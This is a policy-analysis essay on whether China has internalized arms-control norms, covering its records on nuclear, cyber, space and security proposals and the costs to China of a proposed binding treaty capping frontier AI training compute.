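Chinese strategists' writings for each other are stronger evidence against the socialization reading. Hiim and Trøan studied a decade of their assessments and found that they generally see arms control in terms of rivalry, as a trap to preserve American superiority. The 2013 edition of an authoritative military textbook called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Such writing was not mainly for foreign governments, so it is better evidence of belief than a speech in Geneva. Johnston expected contact to weaken this way of thinking, but among these strategists it has grown stronger.

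That contact has included soldiers as well as diplomats. Semi-official nuclear dialogues let missile officers hear from foreign experts, but the Pentagon stopped funding them in 2019 because official talks had made no progress. Unofficial meetings continue. In November 2026 former American officials met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, according to NTI (2026). Wu hopes such meetings will help China learn to value reassurance, though his article suggests that some Chinese experts already do and have not yet changed policy.

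The instrumental reading also has trouble explaining China's position on launch notification. If China accepts any useful agreement that demands little of it, it should be willing to sign new agreements to announce missile launches in advance. It already has one with Russia, and it voluntarily warned the United States before tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, yet it refuses to sign more. One possible explanation is that China is withholding such agreements as bargaining chips, which would fit its suspension of arms control talks over Taiwan. Wu attributes the refusal to Chinese officials' distrust of arms control itself. If so, beliefs do shape Chinese policy, but China formed those beliefs under nuclear threat in the 1950s and 1960s, before it joined the arms control institutions.

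ECFR describes a proposal that could show which explanation is right. China, Russia and the United States would each limit themselves to 700 intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and bombers ready for use, the old New START limit. SIPRI's figures give China 567 launchers of these types, so it could agree without dismantling anything. Accepting would therefore reveal little about its motives. Refusing a ceiling above its own forces would mean that China either plans to exceed it or objects to numerical limits as such.

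## Does China now write the norms rather than learn them?

China has turned down every nuclear ceiling that others proposed, but it has made several security proposals of its own. It and Russia drafted a code of conduct for the internet and a treaty against weapons in space, and in 2022 Xi Jinping launched a Global Security Initiative. China has also proposed a nuclear no-first-use treaty and rules for governing AI. If it has become a norm shaper, a state that writes or rewrites international norms instead of only adopting them, then it no longer has the role Johnston's theory gives it, that of a newcomer learning from the rest of the group.

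### Socialization in both directions

In 2012 Xiaoyu Pu, a political scientist then at Princeton, argued that socialization is a two-way process. Stuenkel (2012) explains in *Who will make the rules in tomorrow's world?*, a review of Pu's article, that earlier theories mostly paired an established power that sets norms with a newcomer that adopts them. In Pu's account, a rising power joins existing institutions to gain legitimacy, applies their norms in its own way, and ends up changing the norms. It can also use the principles of the international order to criticise the leading state. Pu accepts that a government might do this either to rise within the order or to prepare to overturn it. Stuenkel objects that Pu offers no clear way to tell which.

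The review also doubted that rising powers had much to propose, and noted how quickly Brazil had retreated from "Responsibility while Protecting", its November 2011 proposal to restrain states that use force to protect civilians. Brazil largely dropped the idea once critics responded. China has been more persistent, submitting revised versions of both the internet code and the space treaty after Western governments rejected the first ones.

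Two-way socialization makes Johnston's evidence harder to interpret. He looked for Chinese conduct moving towards norms that others already held. If China helped to write a norm, its compliance may show only that the norm suits its interests. The conditions that made Chinese delegates open to persuasion in the 1990s have also weakened, because officials who have publicly promoted a doctrine for 15 years have a position to defend.

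Kobayashi, Krause and Yuan (2022), in *Socialisation*, describe competitive socialisation, in which a state internalizes the dominant norms to catch up with the powers that set them. Their examples include imperial Russia, whose elites adopted French as the language of diplomacy, and Japan after 1868. They distinguish this from tactical imitation, such as China's annual reports on human rights in the United States, which use a norm to embarrass the country that set it. If they are right, rivalry with Washington does not show that China's acceptance of a norm is insincere.

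Kobayashi and colleagues' theory gives limited reason to expect restraint. Japan mastered Western diplomacy and law but still walked out of the League of Nations in 1933. They also exclude attempts to rewrite norms, which they say need a different theory. Their argument therefore covers Chinese peacekeeping, one of their cases, better than China's drafts on cyberspace.

*Contesting within Order* (2020) argues that China has learned how international bureaucracies work and how to use them for political goals. It has also accepted norms that let different kinds of states live side by side, but only partly accepted norms about how states treat their own people. Learning to use a bureaucracy is close to what Johnston called mimicking, except that China is no longer a novice and knows the procedures as well as other states do.

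### Cyber sovereignty

China's central idea about the internet is cyber sovereignty, the claim that each government may regulate the networks, data and content within its borders without foreign interference. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, reviewed Chinese documents from 2010 to 2023 and interviewed officials and scholars in China. They find that Beijing also promotes a balance between security and economic development, and multilateralism, under which governments write the rules, preferably at the UN. China therefore favours setting internet standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, over the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers. Western governments have preferred to share decisions with companies, engineers and civil society.

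In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct for information security. They sent a revised version in January 2015, together with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Signatories would have promised not to use information technology against international peace, and to cooperate against online material that incites terrorism, separatism or extremism. Western governments feared the code would give censorship international approval, and the General Assembly never adopted it.

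In the UN's expert groups on cyber security, China also had to bargain over other states' ideas. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies to cyberspace. The 2015 group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against damaging other states' critical infrastructure. The 2017 group broke down, largely over how the laws of war and the right of self-defence apply online. In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed by consensus to create a permanent forum.

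China's conduct has strained the infrastructure norm. In February 2024 American agencies said Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications operators so that they could disrupt those services in a conflict. China denied it. Entering a network without damaging it may not breach the norm, but if the accusation is true, the hackers were preparing to breach it.

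The UN cybercrime convention is the closest China's preferred approach has come to binding law. Russia initiated it, and China was among the 72 states that signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention defines offences such as illegal access and online child abuse, and sets rules for sharing evidence across borders, according to VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*. Estonia, which blamed Russia for a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, became the 78th signatory in June 2026, according to a Russian legal news report, RAPSI's *Эстония подписала Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026).

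Britain and France have signed too, while the United States says it is still reviewing the text. The convention will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and in 2026 there were only three, according to *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills* by FIRE, an American free speech group. FIRE objects that the treaty requires governments to help each other investigate any "serious" crime, defined as one punishable by at least four years in prison. A country that jails people for their opinions could therefore ask others for evidence against them.

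Negotiators left out most of the speech offences in Russia's original draft, and China signed the narrower text. The treaty would place little burden on China, which would have to consider foreign requests for evidence about hackers on its territory but could refuse any that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The pledge against commercial cyber theft came from the United States, and it required China to stop a practice that American officials said was vast in scale. Washington distinguishes spying for national security, which it treats as normal, from stealing secrets to help companies compete. No Chinese leader had recognised this distinction before 2015, according to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021). In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for economic espionage,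 and by August 2015 it was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

Xi and Barack Obama announced the pledge at the White House on 25 September 2015. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give its companies an advantage. Three days earlier Xi had gone further in a Seattle speech, promising that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. The G20 adopted almost the same wording two months later, and China made similar promises to Britain and Australia.

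The best public data on what followed come from FireEye, an American company that investigates break-ins for its customers. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. Of these intrusions, 182 hit networks in the United States. Active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

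Nearly half of that fall came at least two months before the pledge. FireEye credits American pressure, the exposure of Chinese hacking units and Xi's own reforms, which centralised military hacking and cracked down on officers who used state resources for private ends. The fall after July 2015 was still steep, and the pledge may have sped it up. But the count includes only intrusions FireEye could see, so it would also have fallen if hackers had become harder to detect. At least 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan after the pledge.

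Whether those intrusions broke the pledge depends on its wording. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), a commentary published on an Australian think tank's site, found few clear violations. A government can deny that it "knowingly" supported a contractor, and much stolen technology has military as well as commercial uses. The clearest case was Boyusec, a company that seemed to work for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. American prosecutors accused its staff of stealing from the engineering group Siemens and other firms. The alleged thefts included satellite-positioning technology with no military application.

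By late 2018 American officials were openly saying that China was breaking its word. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said so, though he added that attacks had dropped dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. That December the United States charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' data, which gave them access to clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein called the hacking a violation of China's 2015 commitment, according to *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*. Britain said it also violated China's promises to London and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

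Burke lists several explanations. Xi may have wanted to rein in his own military anyway, or may have seen the promise as a personal one to Obama that lapsed when Trump took office. Chinese officials may also have classed the theft of dual-use technology as national security, which became easier once Trump's officials began to treat economic security as part of national security. All three fit the instrumental reading. The pledge followed a threat of sanctions, and Burke describes it eroding as relations with Washington worsened. China still recognized the norm, since it denied the hacking instead of defending it, but there is little sign that it had internalized the norm.

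### Outer space

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a ground-launched missile. The collision left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. Beijing took 12 days to confirm the test. The Soviet Union and the United States had both tested anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, and no treaty forbade the Chinese test.

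Thirteen months later China and Russia gave the Conference on Disarmament a draft treaty banning weapons in space and the threat or use of force against objects there. They submitted a revised text in 2014. The treaty would forbid states from putting weapons in orbit or attacking each other's satellites, but would let them build ground-launched missiles like the one China had used and test them on their own satellites.

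Critics call the draft unverifiable because it leaves inspection provisions to a possible later protocol. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a weapon. In January 2022 a Chinese spacecraft, Shijian-21, attached itself to a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of the way. The same machine could disable a working satellite, and an observer on the ground could not tell which job it was built for. Meier and Staack report that Western governments therefore want rules on behaviour in space instead of on objects.

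The United States proposed such a rule in 2022. It promised in April not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and in December the General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise. The vote was 155 to 9, with China and Russia opposed. Anyone with good radar can check compliance, because a destroyed satellite leaves debris.

Chinese diplomats argued that the resolution banned only testing and left states free to develop, produce and use the weapons. The United States had destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and so needed fewer tests than other states. In 1964 China had made much the same complaint about the Moscow test ban.

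Neither reading explains the vote well. China had not destroyed a satellite since 2007 and has its own space station to protect from debris, so the promise would have required little of it. A government acting out of self-interest might have made the promise and taken the credit. On the socialization reading, a vote of 155 to 9 should have embarrassed Beijing into at least abstaining, as India did despite its own test in 2019. China had given way to a similar majority in 1996. But the resolution was not binding, and Russia also voted against it, which may have made isolation easier to bear.

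China has been reluctant to hold its partner Russia to a space rule that both have accepted. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, after Washington accused Russia of developing one. Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained.

### The Global Security Initiative

Xi announced the Global Security Initiative in April 2022, eight weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. He asked states to respect each other's sovereignty and territorial integrity, to settle disputes peacefully, to reject bloc confrontation and to take every country's "legitimate security concerns" seriously. A concept paper followed in February 2023. Neither text limits military forces or provides for verification.

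The initiative's first principle is "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". Chinese delegates encountered the idea of common security in the ASEAN Regional Forum and began to repeat it in 1996. China later reworked this foreign concept and promoted it internationally, much as Pu described. In the Forum, the concept had come with practical measures such as publishing defence policies. Xi's version puts more weight on opposing military alliances, and China has no large alliances to give up.

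China says that more than 100 countries and international organisations support the initiative. That support is often a sentence in a joint statement with Beijing, which obliges the other government to do very little. American and European officials have been wary because Russia had used the same language about indivisible security to justify its demands on NATO. China cites the March 2023 agreement to restore relations between Saudi Arabia and Iran, reached in Beijing, as an example of the initiative at work, although Iraq and Oman had hosted the earlier rounds of talks. In September 2025 Xi added a Global Governance Initiative, which calls for a stronger UN and a larger voice for developing countries.

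### What each proposal would cost

| Proposal | Author | Burden on China | Burden on its rivals | Could others check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security code (2011, 2015) | China, Russia and partners | Small, since China already controls its internet | Large for states that protect online speech | Hardly | Never adopted |
| Space weapons treaty (2008, 2014) | China and Russia | Small, since it keeps ground-launched missiles | Large for the United States, which plans interceptors in orbit | Not under the draft | No negotiations |
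| Commercial hacking pledge (2015) | United States | Large | Small for the United States, which says it does not steal for companies | In part, when victims trace an intrusion | China accepted, then kept it in part |
| End to destructive satellite tests (2022) | United States | Small to moderate | Small, since the United States had already tested | Yes | China voted against |
| Global Security Initiative (2022) | China | None that is definite | Political pressure on American alliances | Nothing to check | Many general endorsements |
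| Cybercrime convention (2025) | Russia | Small | Moderate, mainly the risk of helping repression | In part | China signed; not in force |

American proposals also place few burdens on the United States. Great powers generally draft rules that restrain others more than themselves, so authorship alone is weak evidence about whether China has been socialized. The table is evidence against the idea that China has become more willing to accept burdens. The pledge on commercial hacking was the most burdensome for China, which accepted it under threat and partly kept it.

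### Taking up rules or learning to use them

A government can write drafts, collect endorsements and praise the UN whether it has accepted rule-based politics or only learned to use it. As with compliance, the test is how it behaves when a rule becomes inconvenient, including a rule it wrote itself.

China faced its first test under the Global Security Initiative as soon as Xi announced it. The initiative's principles include respect for territorial integrity, and Russia was then occupying part of Ukraine. China had abstained when the General Assembly condemned the invasion in March 2022, and it has not condemned Russia since. It says that it respects Ukraine's territory and also understands Russia's security concerns. The initiative contains both principles, so China can use it to defend almost any position.

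China is also inconsistent about what form rules should take. Meier and Staack note that Beijing distrusts codes of conduct because it sees them as possible interference in its internal affairs, yet its own proposal for the internet was a voluntary code. A plausible explanation is that China cares more about sovereignty than about form, since the code itself protected states from interference. If so, China's firmest international norm would be sovereignty, which limits how far any other norm can reach.

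Some of China's drafting looks more like ordinary cooperation. With Pakistan and Brazil, it proposed the Tianjin guidelines, which countries can use to write codes of conduct for biologists, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention widely supported them. China also wrote the first draft of a UN convention on negotiable cargo documents, which makes it easier to finance goods travelling by land. It signed the convention with 25 other states in Ghana in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Китай и еще 25 стран подписали Конвенцию ООН об оборотных грузовых документах* (2026). These texts bind or guide everyone equally. But neither affects China's armed forces, and both readings predict cooperation where all sides gain.

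Chen and Gao conclude that China is not yet a revisionist power in cyberspace, because it promotes its ideas through existing forums and wants to strengthen the UN's role. China's reach inside the UN is limited. According to Meier and Staack, by 2022 Chinese nationals had held 13 top posts in UN specialised agencies since 1971, while Americans had held about five times as many. Working through the UN is good evidence that China values the institution but weaker evidence that it would obey it, because each state has one vote in the General Assembly and many developing countries are sympathetic to Beijing.

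A revised space treaty would be more revealing. China could offer to give up ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, with an immediate ban on destructive tests, in return for an American promise to keep interceptors out of orbit. The offer would show that China is willing to give up a weapon it already has in exchange for a rule, a concession that none of its own security proposals has yet included. The offer alone would not show that China had internalized a norm, because America's planned Golden Dome gives Beijing a strong reason to want the exchange.

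## How would binding AI limits differ from past arms control in China's costs and benefits?

The arms control treaties China has joined since 1980 mostly limit weapons, which earn little in peacetime. A limit on frontier AI would restrict a technology that Chinese companies sell and the army wants, and that still depends heavily on foreign chips. How much China would lose depends on the terms, and one group of researchers has drafted a full set.

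### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, propose fifteen articles to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think developers would probably lose control of such a system, and that human extinction is a plausible result. They want to halt progress until someone solves that problem, which could take decades.

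The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

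When Moscow and Washington capped underground explosions in the 1970s, Beijing mocked the cap as too high to matter. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year, so after three years a run of 10²⁴ would match one of 27 × 10²⁴ today. For the same reason, the draft would ban research into more efficient training, better AI chips and better ways of making them.

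Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so the draft controls those too. Within 120 days each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those 16 chips would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner with so few could hardly carry out a banned run. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but any sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council.

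That council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Either could veto the technical body's actions. Members could request up to 20 challenge inspections a year of suspected sites in any one country, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would first have to approve each request by consensus, so China could block an inspection of its own territory. Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the test ban gives an accused government that power.

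If a government broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A government that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. The United States only had to give notice to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their proposed agreement, and that it would give up the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information, and hurt industry and financial markets. They suggest building up to it through smaller steps, such as advance notice of large training runs.

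### How far behind is China?

Several organisations have compared Chinese and American models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined. Business Today (2026) reports the figure for the gap from Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the state newspaper China Daily gives a similar figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The other sources are *China's AI runs on American chips* from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit; *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology; and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* from Tom's Hardware, a computing news site.

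| Source | Date | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models from 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Business Today, citing Stanford | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| DeepSeek's own test results, as read by CAISI | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI's tests | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
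| ChinaTalk | Undated | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Late November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek picked the tests in its own report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included tests that outside developers could not have trained on. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a software test that CAISI had never published, they scored 44 and 78. When the best models are near full marks, a gap of a few percentage points can hide a large difference in ability, which may be why Stanford's figure looks so small.

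Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones. That gap doesn't directly measure China's lag, because China makes many but not all of the leading open models, and some Chinese models are closed. Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. The average open-weight gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would be seven months rather than four.

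The lag may also be growing. In late 2026 Washington tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent American chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reportedly delayed releases as a result. American companies have also made distillation (training one model on another's answers) harder. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that these curbs could lead to a lag of nine months.

Estimates of the compute gap are much larger, but they vary. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, which would give China about 6 per cent as much. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. The lower figure covers one year of China's own production, whereas its total stock also includes American chips that it bought or smuggled.

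ChinaTalk argues that, despite having so few chips, Chinese developers stay close to American ones because they distil American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and pick up published or leaked ideas. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

### What China would lose and gain

China's most obvious loss would be the value of better models. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services rather than build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental work a human can. Much of that could continue under the draft, because companies could still run existing models and build specialised ones. But most of the leading Chinese models of 2025 took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by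 Epoch AI's estimates, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, so the draft would prohibit new general models of the same size. Chan also notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI. Unlike the test ban, which restricted weapons designers, this limit would also restrict commercial companies.

China would also give up the chance to overtake the United States. It would be in second place without a treaty too, at least for now, but a treaty would fix it there. The ban on chip research would make that position hard to escape, because China could not develop better chips and the United States could veto any sale of the machines to make them. China would have a veto too, but it would carry less weight because China has less to sell.

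China would lose more secrecy than under any treaty it has joined. American inspectors would work inside Chinese training facilities with access to the code and data, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. China would also have to register the location of its large chip clusters, including any built from smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think China has between 100,000 and a million smuggled chips. Because the treaty would permit attacks on data centres, Chinese strategists would worry that the register could be used to choose targets, as a list of missile sites could. The register would reveal little about the largest sites, which are hard to hide because of their size and power use, but more about military sites and smaller clusters.

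In return, China would get American restraint, which is worth more when the American lead is large. The ceiling would also constrain American developers more. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels both figures speculative. To fit under 10²⁴, a new GPT-5 would have to be trained with a 66th of the compute, and a new DeepSeek R1 with a quarter. But American companies could keep using their existing models, and they have more chips to run them on. The test ban had a similar effect, since the United States had to stop testing but kept its much larger store of test results.

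China's dependence on foreign chips gives Washington a penalty that it never had over Chinese warheads. But Washington already restricts chip sales to China, and it cannot threaten to cut off chips it already withholds. The draft would partly solve this problem by normally letting members buy AI chips from each other, which would give China a legal supply that it would lose if it cheated. That might be the largest economic benefit on offer, but it is hard to imagine Congress approving it.

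Two other considerations have little parallel in the earlier treaties. A seat on a two-member council would give China formal equality with the United States, which it has never had in nuclear arms control. An uncontrolled AI could also harm the country that built it. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would see the limit as protecting them even without inspections, and part of the burden would disappear. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about this risk.

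### A cap that binds the leader and a cap that binds both

A ceiling of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped GPT-5 in 2025 but left DeepSeek room to make its training runs five times larger. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would have stopped both. Under the higher ceiling, American developers could not scale up further, while Chinese developers could. A seven-month lag is about 8 index points at the old American pace of 14 points a year. Chinese developers would close that gap in seven months at the same pace, or in 14 months if they could manage only half of it without new American models to follow. American developers would also find better algorithms under the ceiling, so catching up would take longer.

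China's decision involves more than whether to comply, because it can also refuse to join. The burden C in the compliance rule therefore needs splitting into F, the uses and chances that the cap takes away, and K, the secrecy lost to inspectors. B is still the value of the other side's restraint, and p the chance that others detect a breach. L is what China loses in reputation and penalties if they do. Assume that the United States would stay in only while it believed China was complying. Compared with having no treaty at all, China's three options are then worth:

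- join and keep the limit: B − F − K
- join and cheat: (1 − p) × B − K − p × L
- stay out: 0

The table uses made-up units, with K at 3 and L at 6.

| Case | B | F | p | Keep | Cheat | Stay out | China's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap binds only the leader at first | 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| Same cap, once Chinese runs reach it | 14 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Keep, narrowly |
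| Cap binds both at once | 14 | 12 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Cheat |
| Same, with better inspections | 14 | 12 | 0.8 | −1 | −5 | 0 | Stay out |
| Same, with a much wider American lead | 20 | 7 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0 | Keep |

In the first row, China complies because the cap requires it to give up almost nothing, so its compliance is not evidence of its beliefs. The third and fourth rows differ only in the quality of the inspections. Better inspections stop the cheating, but here they lead China to refuse the treaty, because complying is not worth the burden in either row. To change that, the treaty would have to offer China more or require it to give up less. If Chinese leaders thought uncontrolled AI was a danger to China worth 4 units, F in the third row would fall from 12 to 8, and China would join and comply.

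In the last row, the wider lead makes American restraint more valuable. It also lowers F, because a country with little hope of catching up gives up less by agreeing to stop. Two American critics of AI arms control disagree about whether this would happen in practice.

### Two sceptics

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China strongly wants an AI treaty, and that this is a reason to refuse one. They say Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American law would make American companies obey, and that China, which is behind in both models and hardware, gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They recommend denying China the technology and going as fast as possible. Dodge has also defended Colin Gray's case against arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They note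 that an AI model largely wrote the middle of the article, so its opening and closing sections are the better guide to their argument.

McGuire handled AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, and before that worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department. He argues that Beijing will not accept real limits while it is only eight months behind and believes it can catch up, and that it would probably break any limits it did accept. Tighter export controls, he says, could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply because superior American models could detect cheating. He thinks an agreement would be impossible to verify before then.

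Dodge and Hochberg describe the case in the third row of the table, where cheating is the best choice, and McGuire describes the cases in the fourth and fifth. They agree that China today would not willingly keep a limit that bound both countries, and they all want tighter export controls. But McGuire wants the controls to lead to an agreement one day, while Dodge and Hochberg expect no cooperation.

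Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China comes mainly from trade agreements, and for arms control they rely on Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union. China's own arms control record gives them mixed support. If the American accusation about June 2020 is true, China hid small nuclear tests. It also partly broke its 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. But it has accepted hundreds of foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it gave up full-scale nuclear tests, which it could not have hidden.

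The test ban also contradicts their second reason. China was the follower, and the ban slowed it more than the leader because it had so little test data. A government that wanted treaties only to catch up would have stayed out and kept testing. In the nuclear talks since 2019, a government that planned to sign and cheat would have welcomed a ceiling on American and Russian warheads, but China refused one. Defenders of the argument could reply that satellites would have caught China cheating on silos, which is the issue in the fourth row. Dodge and Hochberg are right that China prefers limits that bind the leader first, but China has been open about this in its demand for "deep cuts first".

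Their second reason also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that they would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. It concludes that the United States could lose only part of its lead if it restricted its own developers' compute. Delaying the release of new models might even widen the lead.

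McGuire writes that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States. That is true of bilateral limits, but the test ban China signed in 1996 was substantive. The ban offers some support for his theory about leads, because China signed when it had no hope of matching the American test record. But the United States had stopped testing in 1992, so fear of American tests can't have been the main reason. China's concern for its international standing explains the signature better.

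The nuclear buildup is a bigger problem for him. In the 1980s each superpower had far more warheads than China, and China did not join the talks. When American missile defences seemed to widen the gap, China built more missiles. The Soviet Union and the United States first limited their missile launchers in 1972, after Moscow had caught up in land-based launchers. A country that is far behind may see a limit as a way to keep it behind.

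McGuire could reply that nuclear weapons are a special case. A few warheads that can survive an attack will deter a much larger power, so China never needed American restraint to be safe. No one knows of an equivalent in AI, where a few weaker models might give no protection against much better ones. If so, a widening American lead would frighten China more than extra American warheads did. It could also push China to become self-sufficient, as the departure of Soviet experts in 1960 did with the bomb. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is already trying to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

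He also suggests that China distrusts arms control partly because it never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of that crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed to a hotline and the 1963 test ban. But China had its own nuclear crises, and concluded from them that it should build more weapons and keep them secret.

A wider lead would also change what Washington wants. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. McGuire's plan needs someone to set that number, because a government that always wants a larger lead will not offer to limit its own AI, however frightened China becomes.

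## What has China done so far when asked to commit on AI?

No government has formally proposed a binding limit on frontier AI to China, so China has never had to accept or refuse one. Since October 2023 it has signed declarations, published its own plans and held talks with the United States. All of its international commitments on AI have been voluntary, and the evidence for the most recent one is an American official's account of a conversation.

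### Declarations and plans

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. He called for AI to stay under human control, for governments to sort AI systems by risk, and for the UN to help govern the technology. He also opposed blocs that obstruct other countries' AI development, an objection plainly aimed at American chip export controls.

Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union, at an AI safety summit in Britain. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and promised to study the risks together. China endorsed a description of the danger that came mainly from Western researchers. But the declaration required nothing of China, and staying away would have left the discussion to the United States and its allies. China did not sign the ministers' statement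 at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025 it signed a declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. The plan mentions risk testing and sharing information about threats, but it does not limit what developers may build. That November, Xi was still asking Asia-Pacific leaders to back the organization. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing countries, according to Asia Times (2026). Like the Global Security Initiative, these proposals give China a leading role and supporters while requiring little of Chinese companies.

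### Geneva, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Their officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans concentrated on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries.

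Some American officials complained afterwards that China had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not engage seriously with the risks of the most advanced models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this to Beijing seeing the talks partly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had once used climate talks. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the delegation, with the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator in supporting roles.

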